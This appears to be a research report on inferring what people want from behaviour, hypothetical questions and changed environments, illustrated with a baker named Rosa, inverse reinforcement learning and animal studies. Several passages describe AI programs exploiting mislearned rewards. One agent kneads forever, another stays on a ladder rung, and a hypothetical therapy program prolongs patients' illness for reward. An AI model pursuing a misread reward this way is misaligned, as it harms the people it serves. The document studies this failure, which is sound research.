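# Asking People What They Would Do in a Changed Environment Instead of Changing It

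## Telling means from ends in what a person does

Inferring what people want from what they do is an old problem in economics and psychology and a newer one in machine learning. It is hard partly because an action looks the same whether it is an end in itself or a means to something else. For example, Rosa bakes a loaf of bread every morning. She may want the bread, the baking, or both, and her behavior so far fits all three explanations. Someone could test them by changing her circumstances, say by leaving good, free bread on her doorstep and seeing whether she still bakes, but it is easier to ask her whether she would.

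Rosa is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour someone observes to learn what she wants. Her environment consists of the options she has, what each requires of her and what each leads to. It includes a working oven, a cupboard of flour and a nearby shop that sells only poor bread. A terminal goal is something she wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something she wants because it leads to something else. If Rosa bakes only because she wants to eat fresh bread, fresh bread is her terminal goal and baking is an instrumental one.

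Two numerical ideas make the distinction exact. A reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is in itself for the demonstrator. The value of a state is the reward she can expect from that situation onwards, including whatever it leads to. A bowl of risen dough has little reward for a Rosa who cares only about eating, but its value is high, because a loaf is an hour away. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, write the relation between the two as

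V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where s is the present situation, a an action, r the reward, p(s′ | s, a) the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and β a number between 0 and 1 that discounts what comes later. The sum runs over all the situations that could come next.

Rosa's behaviour does not show whether she wants the bread, the baking or both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose staying in bed is worth 0 to her. If she wants only the bread, she might get 10 from the loaf and lose 2 to the work, for a total of 8. If she loves baking and is indifferent to bread, she might get 8 from the work and nothing from the loaf. If she wants both, she might get 3 from the work and 5 from the loaf. The total is 8 in each case, so she gets up and bakes.

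Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Most methods repeatedly propose a reward function, work out how a person with those rewards would act, compare this with the record and adjust the function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. If Rosa bakes on 95% of mornings, baking gets log 0.95, or about −0.05, and staying in bed gets log 0.05, or about −3. These rewards fit her record perfectly in the standard statistical model of choice, but they explain her baking only by her tendency to bake. They also imply that she will go on baking on 95% of mornings whatever is left on her doorstep. Without further assumptions, observing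 more mornings of the same sort will not remove the ambiguity.

### When an assistant guesses wrongly

Suppose Rosa has an assistant, human or software. If it concludes that she bakes because she wants bread, it orders a daily delivery and stops buying flour. But if she actually loves baking and is indifferent to bread, the value of her morning falls from 8 to 0. If it concludes that she loves baking, it buys her a better oven. That oven is wasted if she only wants to eat the bread, because she keeps baking for a net 8 when a delivered loaf would have given her 10.

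*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts from a similar case, in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health but would rather have ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

They also show that a small error of this kind can do great damage. Their mathematical example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so leaving takes a long time. The agent can move from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal in one step, and then it returns to the common state. For a Rosa who wants only bread, the instrumental goal could be kneading and the terminal goal a fresh loaf. With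 M = 20 and ε = 0.01, finishing the loaf each time earns about 0.19 per period on average. If the assistant mistakes kneading for a minor pleasure and gives it a reward of 1, it will calculate that the best plan is to knead forever, earning 1 per period, against about 0.21 for finishing loaves. Rosa's true reward under that plan is −1 in every period, the worst result available.

The theorem covers only this small example, and the authors say the damage depends on the desired outcome being rare and the unpleasant step towards it being repeatable at will. Neither condition is unusual. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which a program learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function that had itself been learned from people. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

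### Three ways to find out

The observer can wait for conditions to change on their own, change the environment and watch what the person does, or ask the person what they would do if the environment were different.

Waiting is usually easy. Sooner or later the oven breaks, or a good bakery opens on the corner, and the observer sees what Rosa does. Public health researchers study such events systematically and call them natural experiments. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define them as events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into groups with different exposure. One of their examples is the minimum price per unit of alcohol that the Scottish government introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with those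 in England, which had no similar policy. This approach raises few ethical problems because the researcher imposes nothing. Craig and colleagues recommend it where a controlled trial would be impossible or unethical, and note that it can also be used to study changes that nobody can reverse.

The trouble is that the wait for a change can be indefinitely long. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and Rawat and Rust note that the rates varied too little for anyone to infer from past data how Danes would respond to a cut. When a change does come, something else may change at the same time. If the bakery opens in the week that Rosa's daughter leaves home, either event could explain why Rosa bakes less, and with a single household there is no comparison group like England.

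An observer who really changes the environment can choose when to do it, and can pick a time when less else is going on. Delivering good bread to Rosa for free would immediately separate some of the explanations of why she bakes. She should stop baking if she only wants to eat, and carry on if she enjoys the work. If she carries on, whether she eats the delivered loaf is a clue to whether she also wants bread.

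An experiment on software agents shows how much changing the environment can add to watching. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) studied two agents that had learned to fetch a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where a sand floor meant the pill was on the left and a grass floor meant it was on the right. Agent B had trained on every combination of floor and pill position. In mazes where floor and pill matched as they had in agent A's training, both agents reached the pill about 99% of the time. When the experimenters moved the pill without regard to the floor, agent B's success did not change, but agent A's fell to about half because it had been following the floor.

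Changes like that are easy to make in software. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this with a method in which the learner picks the altered environment where it would next learn most from watching an expert. Its examples are a robotics laboratory that can vary the weight or friction of objects and a driving simulator that can vary the road. In both, the scarce resource is the expert's time. Rosa bakes every morning anyway, but someone would have to pay to alter her kitchen.

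Deliveries would have to continue for some weeks, until free bread stopped being a novelty. Ending them would not undo all their effects, since her sourdough starter may have died and she may have lost the habit of getting up early. Free bread is also a mild intervention compared with what other tests would require. Testing whether a person would still work without needing the money takes a very large sum, and no researcher could decently arrange to test whether a person would stay in a marriage if freed from its obligations.

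Good Authority's *How to make field experiments more ethical* lists four questions about any such study: whether the researcher is responsible for manipulating people, whether it happens without their consent, whether it is likely to harm some of them, and whether the possible harms outweigh the benefits. A researcher who arranged secret deliveries to Rosa would be responsible for manipulating her without her consent, but probably wouldn't harm her. In *Subjects' and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, respondents consistently rated experiments without consent as less acceptable, and for some designs up to half said they would rather not be included unless they had agreed. Asking Rosa's permission removes that objection but somewhat weakens the evidence, because she then knows that someone is waiting to see whether she bakes.

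Asking Rosa takes a minute and leaves nothing to undo. It usually raises few ethical problems, though some questions are intrusive and some may make people hope for free bread. A hypothetical question asks what a person would do or prefer in an environment they are not in, including one that does not exist yet. Blass, Lach and Manski (2008) write in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models* that researchers usually pose such scenarios because data on actual choices are not available. A question can also be about a past event. Déletang and colleagues can rewind their simulator and replay an episode with one thing changed. Nobody can replay Rosa's Tuesday, but one can ask what she would have done that morning if a loaf had been on the step.

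Economists call a preference inferred from actual choices a revealed preference, and one inferred from answers to hypothetical questions a stated preference. Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the situation is real. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) calls it arguably the most fundamental issue for hypothetical survey methods. Researchers still use these methods, partly because they are cheap and partly because real choices also have defects as evidence. Part II of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), which traces the dispute over stated preferences back to 1931, lists two of these defects: the analyst often cannot tell which options a buyer considered, and market forces leave too little variation in what is on offer.

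### Four kinds of question

The simplest question asks Rosa to predict what she would do: "If good bread came free every morning, would you still bake?" Even an honest and well-informed yes or no carries less information than it seems to. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Manski (1989) assumes that people answer as well as anyone could, so "yes" means only that the action is more likely than not. If every respondent has a 51% chance of doing something, all of them will correctly say yes and about half will do it. The gap comes from things they could not know when they answered, not from misjudging themselves.

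Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer. Manski distinguishes a prediction ("do you expect to stop baking?") from a forced choice ("if you had to decide now, would you stop?"). Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 60% chance that the delivered bread will be good, in which case she would slightly prefer to stop, and a 40% chance that it will be stale, in which case she would much prefer to go on. She should predict that she will stop, since good bread is more likely. But if she had to decide now, she might well keep baking, because being stuck with stale bread would be much worse for her than baking unnecessarily.

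One can instead ask for a probability: "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that you would still bake?" Bigazzi and Hassanpour (2026) did this in *Elicited Choice Probability to Account for Uncertain Responses*, asking participants in e-bike rebate programmes in British Columbia what they would have done without the rebate: bought the same e-bike, a different one, a conventional bicycle or none. Respondents spread 100% over the four options in steps of 20. Of 1,117 people, 59% gave more than one option some chance, although the favourite averaged around 77%. A yes-or-no format would have hidden that doubt, but it would have mattered less for the group totals, which moved by under five percentage points when only each person's favourite was counted.

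Asking for probabilities does not make a vague question precise. Manski (1999) points out that a written scenario leaves out things a person would know in the real situation, so her answer mixes what she prefers with what she expects. If Rosa gives a 70% chance that she would still bake, that figure may partly reflect suspicion about the quality of free bread. Manski (2004) concludes that economists cannot learn much from choice data alone when people decide with partial information, and proposes combining those data with the probabilities people report.

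A third approach asks people to judge behaviour that is described or shown to them, with questions such as "Here are two mornings. Which is better?" Developers often train software on comparisons of this sort, and Marklund and colleagues show how they can again confuse means with ends. Suppose one clip ends with Rosa's dough in the oven and the other with her still in bed. If Rosa only wants to eat, she may prefer the first clip because she knows that bread is coming. A standard learning method assumes that she is judging only what the clip contains, so it treats the dough as good in itself. In the limiting case they analyse, each comparison covers a single step and the data are unlimited. The learned reward function then equals the value of each state plus a constant, so the method has learned value without separately identifying what is good in itself. Describing what becomes of the loaf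 reduces the problem.

Last, the observer can ask Rosa why she bakes. This asks directly about her motives, but it relies on Rosa knowing them and on the observer understanding what she means by "I enjoy it." She may enjoy the baking, the smell of the loaf, or having the kitchen to herself at six in the morning. No single later observation would show that her answer was wrong.

The rest of this report is mainly about predicted actions and predicted probabilities. Both are about what Rosa will or will not do, so anyone willing to buy the bread can check them.

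## What changing the environment can prove

Buying the bread would be a real change, meaning that someone actually alters the environment and then observes what Rosa does. We can't learn more from her predictions than from a real change, because even a perfect prediction of what she would do with free bread is only as informative as watching her do it.

### Why one kitchen is not enough

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour in a single environment does not determine the reward function.

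One kind of ambiguity is representational unidentifiability. Rewards have no natural unit or zero, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Any record of behavior also fits a person who is indifferent to everything, since she might happen to bake every morning. No experiment removes this ambiguity, but it matters little because the choice of unit and zero doesn't affect what Rosa will do, and few observers would seriously suppose that she is indifferent to everything.

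Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen but different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which it passes on the way. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding too. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which limits how much more rewarding x can be than y.

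A formula that Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) use in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how much a single environment leaves open. It applies to a person whose choices are partly random, with better actions more likely. Every reward function of the following form fits such a person's behaviour perfectly:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

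Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, λ measures how random her choices are, and β is the discount factor as before. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each situation s. Setting all of these numbers to zero gives Rawat and Rust's logarithmic rewards.

The terms in v shift reward from one moment to another. Suppose an observer credits Rosa with 5 points when her dough has risen and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for the discount, at her next step. The two amounts cancel whatever she does, so she acts as before. The observer therefore cannot tell from her mornings whether she likes the dough or the bread that follows it.

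### Mistaking value for reward

Crediting the dough with reward that belongs to the bread treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues define this mistake precisely. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward with value if, after a suitable change of unit and zero,

r̂ = (1 − w) r + w V

where r is the true reward, V is the value, and w, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1.

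Their three-state example, in which a program ends up kneading forever, shows how small w can be. Value here counts reward above the long-run average. With the earlier numbers, and measured from the common state, the value is about 18.6 for kneading and 19.8 for the loaf. Kneading is almost as valuable as the loaf because the loaf is one step away, while someone in the common state needs a hundred attempts on average to begin.

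Now suppose the learned function is 93% reward and 7% value. It gives kneading about +0.37 instead of −1. A program that maximises this function will knead forever, because kneading appears to earn 0.37 per period and finishing loaves only 0.20. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any share of value, however small, makes the program knead forever if the loaf is rewarding enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

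Learning from one-step comparisons can return value plus a constant, which is the case where w = 1. Suppose Rosa compares two one-step clips that start in the same situation, one ending in situation A and the other in situation B. Marklund and colleagues assume that she judges a clip by the reward within it plus the value of where it stops. The shared start cancels, so the chance that she prefers the clip ending in A depends on V(A) − V(B). The standard method assumes that it depends on r̂(A) − r̂(B). Given unlimited comparisons that link all the situations together, the method can match her choices only if these differences are always equal, so r̂ must equal V plus a constant. It then scores kneading 18.6 points above the common state, although she dislikes kneading. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

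In one hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues, a program treats obsessive-compulsive disorder and learns its rewards from choices between therapists' transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, so the program may learn to reward it. If it does, it gets the most reward by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely, because a cured patient stops coming. Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their exact definition, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

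Changing the environment can expose the mistake because it changes value and, if all goes well, leaves reward unchanged. If Rosa only wants to eat, free bread makes risen dough nearly worthless to her, but if she likes dough for itself, she still likes it as much as before.

### What more environments add

Amin and Singh ask how many environments would be needed by an observer who could use any environment. Their procedure first finds the best and worst situations by pairing situations off and letting the person either stay where she is or move to the other one in the pair. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. Then, in every remaining situation, the procedure offers her a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until she is indifferent places that situation on a scale from 0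 to 1.

The number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is now the error the observer will accept. For 1,000 situations and an error of 0.01, the observer needs about ten environments to find the best situation, another ten to find the worst and seven more to settle the rest. That is only about 27 environments, but in each one the observer must see what the person would do in all 1,000 situations. The environments are also very strange. Rosa would have to choose between having risen dough forever and a lottery over the best and worst things that could happen to her. Amin and Singh themselves call such power over a person's environment unrealistic.

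They therefore also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to a simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The experimenter had to recover these numbers from the agent's movements. They tried standard methods on 100 random mazes, one maze at a time, and even the best combination of method and maze got some square wrong by more than 5 points. They did better when the experimenter chose a series of mazes, each time picking the one expected to rule out the most reward functions.

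Rolland and colleagues ask what two environments can reveal about the reward when nobody designed them for that purpose. Each environment gives a version of their formula with its own unknown v. Because the reward is the same in both, the two versions must agree for every situation and every action. This produces linear equations in the two value functions, with 2|S| unknowns if there are |S| situations. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that they fix everything except one number.

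The condition fails if the second environment is a copy of the first, since any v then satisfies the equations. It can hold after a modest change. In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance of a random slip from 20% to 40% was enough. The condition also held in all 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 situations and 5 actions. The two "experts" in the title can be one person before and after a change, so the result applies to Rosa if her kitchen changes while her tastes stay the same.

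Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot identify the full reward function, however many environments they see, if part of the situation develops independently of everything else, including what the person does. The weather is an example. Rosa may love sunny mornings, but she cannot make the sun shine, so her choices cannot show how much she loves them.

An observer who only wants to predict whether she will bake may not need to know exactly what she values. In a simulated grid with changeable wind, data from four experts were not enough to fully identify the reward, yet a program trained on the reward recovered from them acted optimally under wind patterns that none of the experts had faced. Prediction therefore requires less than full identification, but it still requires that the new environment not introduce a contrast that the old ones lacked.

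*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) tested how much changing the environment helps when data is limited. Its method searches for the environment where the current estimate of the reward is likely to do worst, then records what an expert does there. The first test used a small maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The method could move obstacles, and it received two of the expert's paths through each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and the lava. Repeated observation in a fixed maze did not reveal all three goals, because the expert only ever visits the nearest one. Placing obstacles at random also failed, and some of the random mazes were impossible to solve.

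Their larger test used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). For each task they made 20 environments for demonstrations and another 10 for testing, by adding walls or changing gravity and the shape of the body. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. For some methods these came from 5 environments, or 10 for the maze, and for others all 50 came from one. The table gives average scores in the test environments, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100.

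| Task | Reward learned from chosen environments | Reward learned from random environments | Reward learned from one environment | Actions copied directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one in every task, though barely in the maze when the environments were random. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and probably in Swimmer, but random selection did at least as well in Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions worked best, so one doesn't always need the reward function. Kleine Buening and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in the maze. The method that learned from a single environment did not improve significantly with more demonstrations, while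 theirs improved up to about 25.

### The person has to adapt

All these results assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so, in each new environment. This assumption is much stronger for Rosa than for a simulated agent. In the first week of deliveries, she may still get up at six out of habit. An observer who takes this as her best response to free bread will conclude that she loves baking. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans do not follow their model. Their results also hold for other forms of randomness in choice, but they leave open whether any of these describes real people better. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their approach can estimate how close to optimal the expert is. That helps with occasional mistakes, but a habit biases her choice in the same direction every morning.

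The observer must also know how Rosa sees the new environment. If she expects the deliveries to stop within a month, she may keep baking so that her starter survives, and an observer who thinks the deliveries are permanent will misread her. Her reward function must also stay the same, which it won't if daily gifts of bread make her feel that her own loaves are pointless. The observer's description of the situation must include what she cares about. If it lists bread, flour and effort but leaves out the quiet of the kitchen at six in the morning, the observer will never attribute her baking to the quiet, however many experiments they run. These errors can arise even when the bread is real, and asking her to imagine the change adds others.

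### If the bread is free and she still bakes

Suppose Rosa adapts perfectly. Let b be how much a loaf is worth to her, e how much she enjoys baking for itself, o the worth of anything else that baking brings her, and c how much she minds the effort. Staying in bed is still worth 0. Without deliveries, she bakes if b + e + o is greater than c. With free bread delivered, she bakes if e + o is greater than c, assuming the delivered loaf is as good as hers and she has no use for a second one.

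If she keeps baking, bread was not her only reason. But the test reveals only the sum of e and o. She may be baking for the neighbour who looks after her daughter, to warm the kitchen, or as insurance against the day the deliveries end. In each case baking is still a means, and e could be zero. To show that she bakes for the sake of baking, the observer would have to remove these other benefits too, and could never be sure that none had been missed.

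If she stops, e may still be well above zero. Suppose she gets 10 from the loaf and 4 from the pleasure of kneading, and loses 6 to the early start and the washing-up. Her total is 8, so she bakes. With free bread, the total falls to −2 and she stops. A Rosa who gets nothing from kneading and loses only 2 to the effort has the same totals, so offering free bread doesn't show which Rosa we have. Helping with the washing-up might. If the help saves each of them a third of the effort, the Rosa who likes kneading is back to 0, and a little more help gets her baking. The other Rosa's total stays below 0 until all the effort is gone, and then it only reaches 0, so she has no reason to bake.

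Each result therefore bounds e + o, which is at least c if Rosa persists and at most c if she stops. A single answer about free bread gives one such bound, but an observer who could vary the effort in steps would find the point where Rosa changes her mind, much as Amin and Singh's procedure does with gambles.

Free bread also makes Rosa richer, which is a second change. The saving on a daily loaf is small, but a lottery win can replace a whole salary. A winner who no longer needs her wages can also afford to sail round the world. If she resigns, she may have enjoyed her job but found something she enjoys more. If she stays, it may be because she can now pay for childcare that makes the job easier.

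Experimenters can separate the two changes by taking away the extra wealth, for example by charging Rosa a fixed weekly sum, whether or not she bakes, equal to what the free bread saves her. Experimenters have tried a version of this with pigeons that worked for their food. They gave the birds free food but halved each portion they earned, so that a bird that kept working at its old rate would get as much food as before. The pigeons worked less and ate less overall. Extra wealth cannot explain that, because the arrangement gave them none. An economic model of labour supply had predicted the result, because each unit of work now earned less food.

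### Animals that work for food they could have free

Researchers have run tests similar to Rosa's on animals many times. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen reported that rats would press a lever for food while identical food was freely available. Biologists call this behaviour contrafreeloading. It doesn't necessarily mean that the animals enjoy the work.

Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, offer a different explanation. In the wild, the best source of food can change without warning, so animals benefit from checking sources that are currently worse. On this account, an animal works for food partly to update its estimate of what that source can provide. The work would then be a means to future meals, as Rosa's baking would be if she baked in case the deliveries stopped.

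Several findings fit this explanation. Inglis and colleagues report that contrafreeloading declines as animals get hungrier, when finding the next meal matters more than learning about later ones. It also declines as the work gets harder. Stopping therefore proves little, because a hungry animal may have as much use for information as before, but something else now outweighs it. *Contrafreeloading in Starlings* (Bean, Mason and Bateson, 1999) describes two experiments that tested whether the birds were exploiting information as a hidden resource. Other work shows that animals that contrafreeload know where to find the best remaining food once the experimenter removes the best source.

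Habit can also produce the effect. Inglis and colleagues accept that after intensive training, animals may work because they have had more exposure to the earned food or have come to associate the lever with eating. Training cannot be the whole explanation, because some animals contrafreeload without any. The behaviour is also less dependable than early reports suggested. In one later experiment with hungry rats, only 3 of 25 preferred the lever, and the others increasingly took the free food.

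Other researchers think working for food may be rewarding in itself. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes a theory that succeeding at a task is rewarding because it gives the animal a sense of control, and notes that this is compatible with gathering information. Research on Grey parrots suggested that birds contrafreeload when they treat the task as play. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* tested this idea on eight kea, a more playful species. The kea worked for food more than the Greys overall, as the idea predicts, but when the free food was identical to the food they had to work for, they chose to work only about as often as expected by chance. No kea preferred shelling walnuts to eating ones already shelled, while two of five Greys did. Play may explain some of the behaviour, but watching a bird open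 a container does not show whether it is playing, learning or both.

The result also depends on what counts as carrying on. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) gave 38 pet dogs ten meals each, with half the food on a tray and half hidden in a fabric mat they had to search. The dogs did not prefer the mat, but they were willing to search it while there was still food on the tray. They therefore contrafreeloaded if willingness to search is enough, but not if the standard is preferring to search. Rosa could easily do the same, eating the delivered loaf on weekdays and baking on Sundays, and she could then honestly answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether she still bakes.

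## What an answer about a changed environment can prove

Rosa's answer to a question about free bread is also behaviour, and its causes can have little to do with how much she likes baking. She may say yes because she loves kneading, because she is proud of her sourdough, or because yes is the friendly answer. To use her answer as evidence, an observer has to judge how likely she would be to give it under each explanation of why she bakes.

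*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a model for economists who have both survey answers and records of real choices. In the model, m̃(x, η) is the chance a person reports of making a choice, where x is the environment in the question and η stands for the hidden traits that drive her choice, such as her tastes and her attitude to risk. The chance that she would actually make that choice is m(x, η). The two functions may differ, which allows for hypothetical bias, but both depend on the same η, and this is the model's only link between her answers and her actions.

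### Why a no can tell more than a yes

Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Rosa values baking for itself. The table gives invented probabilities for four things the observer might learn next. Even actually changing the environment would not settle the question, since she might stop baking although she enjoys it, or continue for some other reason. Her answers are also biased towards yes.

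| What the observer learns | Chance if she values baking for itself | Chance if she does not | Probability afterwards that she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets free bread and still bakes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| She gets free bread and stops | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| She answers "yes, I still would" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| She answers "no" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

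odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | she values baking for itself) / P(evidence | she does not)

Seeing Rosa carry on after the change multiplies the odds that she loves baking by 9. If she only says that she would carry on, the odds go up by a factor of about 2.4, because 40% of people who don't care about baking would say the same. If she says she wouldn't, the odds are divided by 12, because hardly anyone who loves baking would say that. If Rosa were embarrassed about how much she enjoys kneading and leaned towards saying no, a yes would be the more informative answer.

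With these numbers, a "no" is slightly stronger evidence than watching her stop. If Rosa loves baking, she might still stop because of a sore wrist or a new job, but she wouldn't think of either when answering. On average, the observer still learns more from the real change. An observer who always picks the more likely explanation would be right 90% of the time after delivering the bread and 77.5% of the time after asking. The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. An observer who initially saw only a 20% chance that Rosa values baking for itself would raise that to 37% after a "yes".

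When an outcome is uncommon, yeses can come true less often than noes even if people aren't biased towards yes. Manski cites a 1970 survey that asked American women whether they intended to have more children. Five years later, 66% of those who had said yes had had another child, while 88% of those who had said no had not. But only 34% of all the women had another child, so a prediction that a woman would have no more was likely to be right even without knowing her answer. The odds of another child were about 1 to 2 overall, 2 to 1 after a yes and 1 to 7 after a no. Each answer therefore changed the odds by nearly a factor of four, so the two were about equally informative.

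### Asking three times

If one yes is weak evidence, the observer might ask again in different words. Suppose Rosa says yes three times and her errors are independent, so that once we know whether she values baking for itself, knowing one answer doesn't help us predict the next. Each yes then multiplies the odds that she values baking for itself by 2.4, and after three the probability reaches 0.93.

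Her errors probably aren't independent. If she says yes because she likes to think of herself as a baker, she will say it however the observer words the question. In the extreme case, the second and third answers repeat the first, and the probability stays at 0.70. Partly shared errors are nearly as bad. Suppose 30% of the people who do not value baking always say yes out of pride, and the other 70% have a one in seven chance of saying it by accident each time. The group as a whole still says yes 40% of the time, but three yeses raise the probability only to 0.74, assuming people who love baking still make independent errors.

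Repeating the question therefore corrects for accidents, such as mishearing it, but not for the bias from pride. Evidence with different weaknesses would be more useful to an observer. Rosa's daughter doesn't have her own sourdough to take pride in, and the family's shopping records don't depend on anyone's self-image.

Changing the form of the question may also help. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the choices people make between options with the prices they put on them. The two often disagree, and many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods fails to measure them. The paper instead assumes that all such measurement is noisy, and it lets the noise differ between the two methods because there is no reason in advance to think it is the same. If that is right, Rosa may have stable preferences even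 if she says she would still bake but puts a low price on her mornings in the kitchen. But noise that differs between methods can still be correlated. Pride, for example, could make her both more likely to say yes and likely to name a higher price.

### Where the errors come from

Some wrong answers involve no mistake by Rosa. The question may leave out something that matters to her, such as whether the free loaf would be sourdough. Or something may happen between the answer and the act. She says yes in March, but when deliveries start in June she has a job with an early shift. Economists use the term "resolvable uncertainty" for what she cannot know when she answers but will know when she acts. In marketing, Sun and Morwitz similarly separate systematic biases in what people report from intentions that change afterwards, in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*.

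Saying yes also doesn't oblige Rosa to get up at six, so she has little reason to weigh the early start against the pleasure. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025), a study of how many people would adopt a digital currency issued by a central bank, notes that people tend to overstate their willingness when a situation is hypothetical. It lists the wish to look good or normal as a separate bias, since being an early adopter may seem progressive. The two biases can act together, because it is easier for Rosa to give the answer that flatters her when she has nothing at stake.

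Rosa may also not know what she would do. The same study cites the economist Jerry Hausman's observation that people often lack well-formed preferences on new issues, and Rosa has never had free bread. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one instead of recalling one they already have. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) summarises this work, including the finding that the form of the answer changes which features of an option people weigh most. If Rosa is making up her mind on the spot, she may answer differently next month. The same answer twice would be mildly reassuring, but she could be wrong about herself both times.

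Finally, Rosa may choose her answer to influence what happens next. *Estimating Demand for a New Product* (2026) lists this strategic bias, along with poor question design and the hypothetical setting, among the reasons people misreport what they would pay. Suppose her assistant is asking. If she thinks a yes will keep the flour coming, she has a reason to say yes even if she would probably stop baking. If she thinks free bread goes only to people who would otherwise have to bake, she has a reason to say no. Unlike the bias from wanting to look good, the direction of strategic bias depends on what she believes the questioner will do, so the observer needs to know that belief.

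Later sections report how large some of these errors were in experiments. The errors need different remedies. A fuller description helps with an underspecified question, but not with early shifts that nobody can foresee. Giving Rosa's answer real consequences may make her think harder, but it cannot give her experience of living with free bread.

### Comparing her answers with each other

Some errors do less harm when the observer looks at how a person's answers change between imagined environments. Méango and colleagues describe one job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever the wage, and another who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one. Both may exaggerate their willingness to work, but they still plainly differ in how much they care about pay.

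The same comparison works for Rosa. Suppose she says there is a 90% chance she would bake if bread were free. If she says 90% again when the question adds that her oven takes twice as long to heat, effort seems to matter little to her. If she says 20%, it matters a lot, even if both figures are too high.

*Estimating Demand for a New Product* proves a related result about prices. Suppose the most that people would truly pay for a loaf is spread evenly from £1 to £5. Raising the price by 50p then loses the same number of buyers wherever the price starts within that range. If everyone overstates their limit by £1, the demand curve shifts but keeps its slope, so a researcher can still correctly estimate how sales respond to price. If the true limits are not spread evenly, the result holds approximately as long as the errors are small and the distribution is fairly flat. However, the researcher's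 estimate of how many loaves will sell at £3 will be too high. The result also doesn't help if Rosa's exaggeration depends on the environment she is imagining, for instance because she is too optimistic about early mornings but not about slow ovens.

### How far a count of yeses can stray

In an analysis of intentions published in 1990, Manski considered the best case, in which everyone judges their own chances correctly. Even then, a yes means only that the person is more likely than not to act. Manski calculated how far the number of people who say yes can differ from the number who act.

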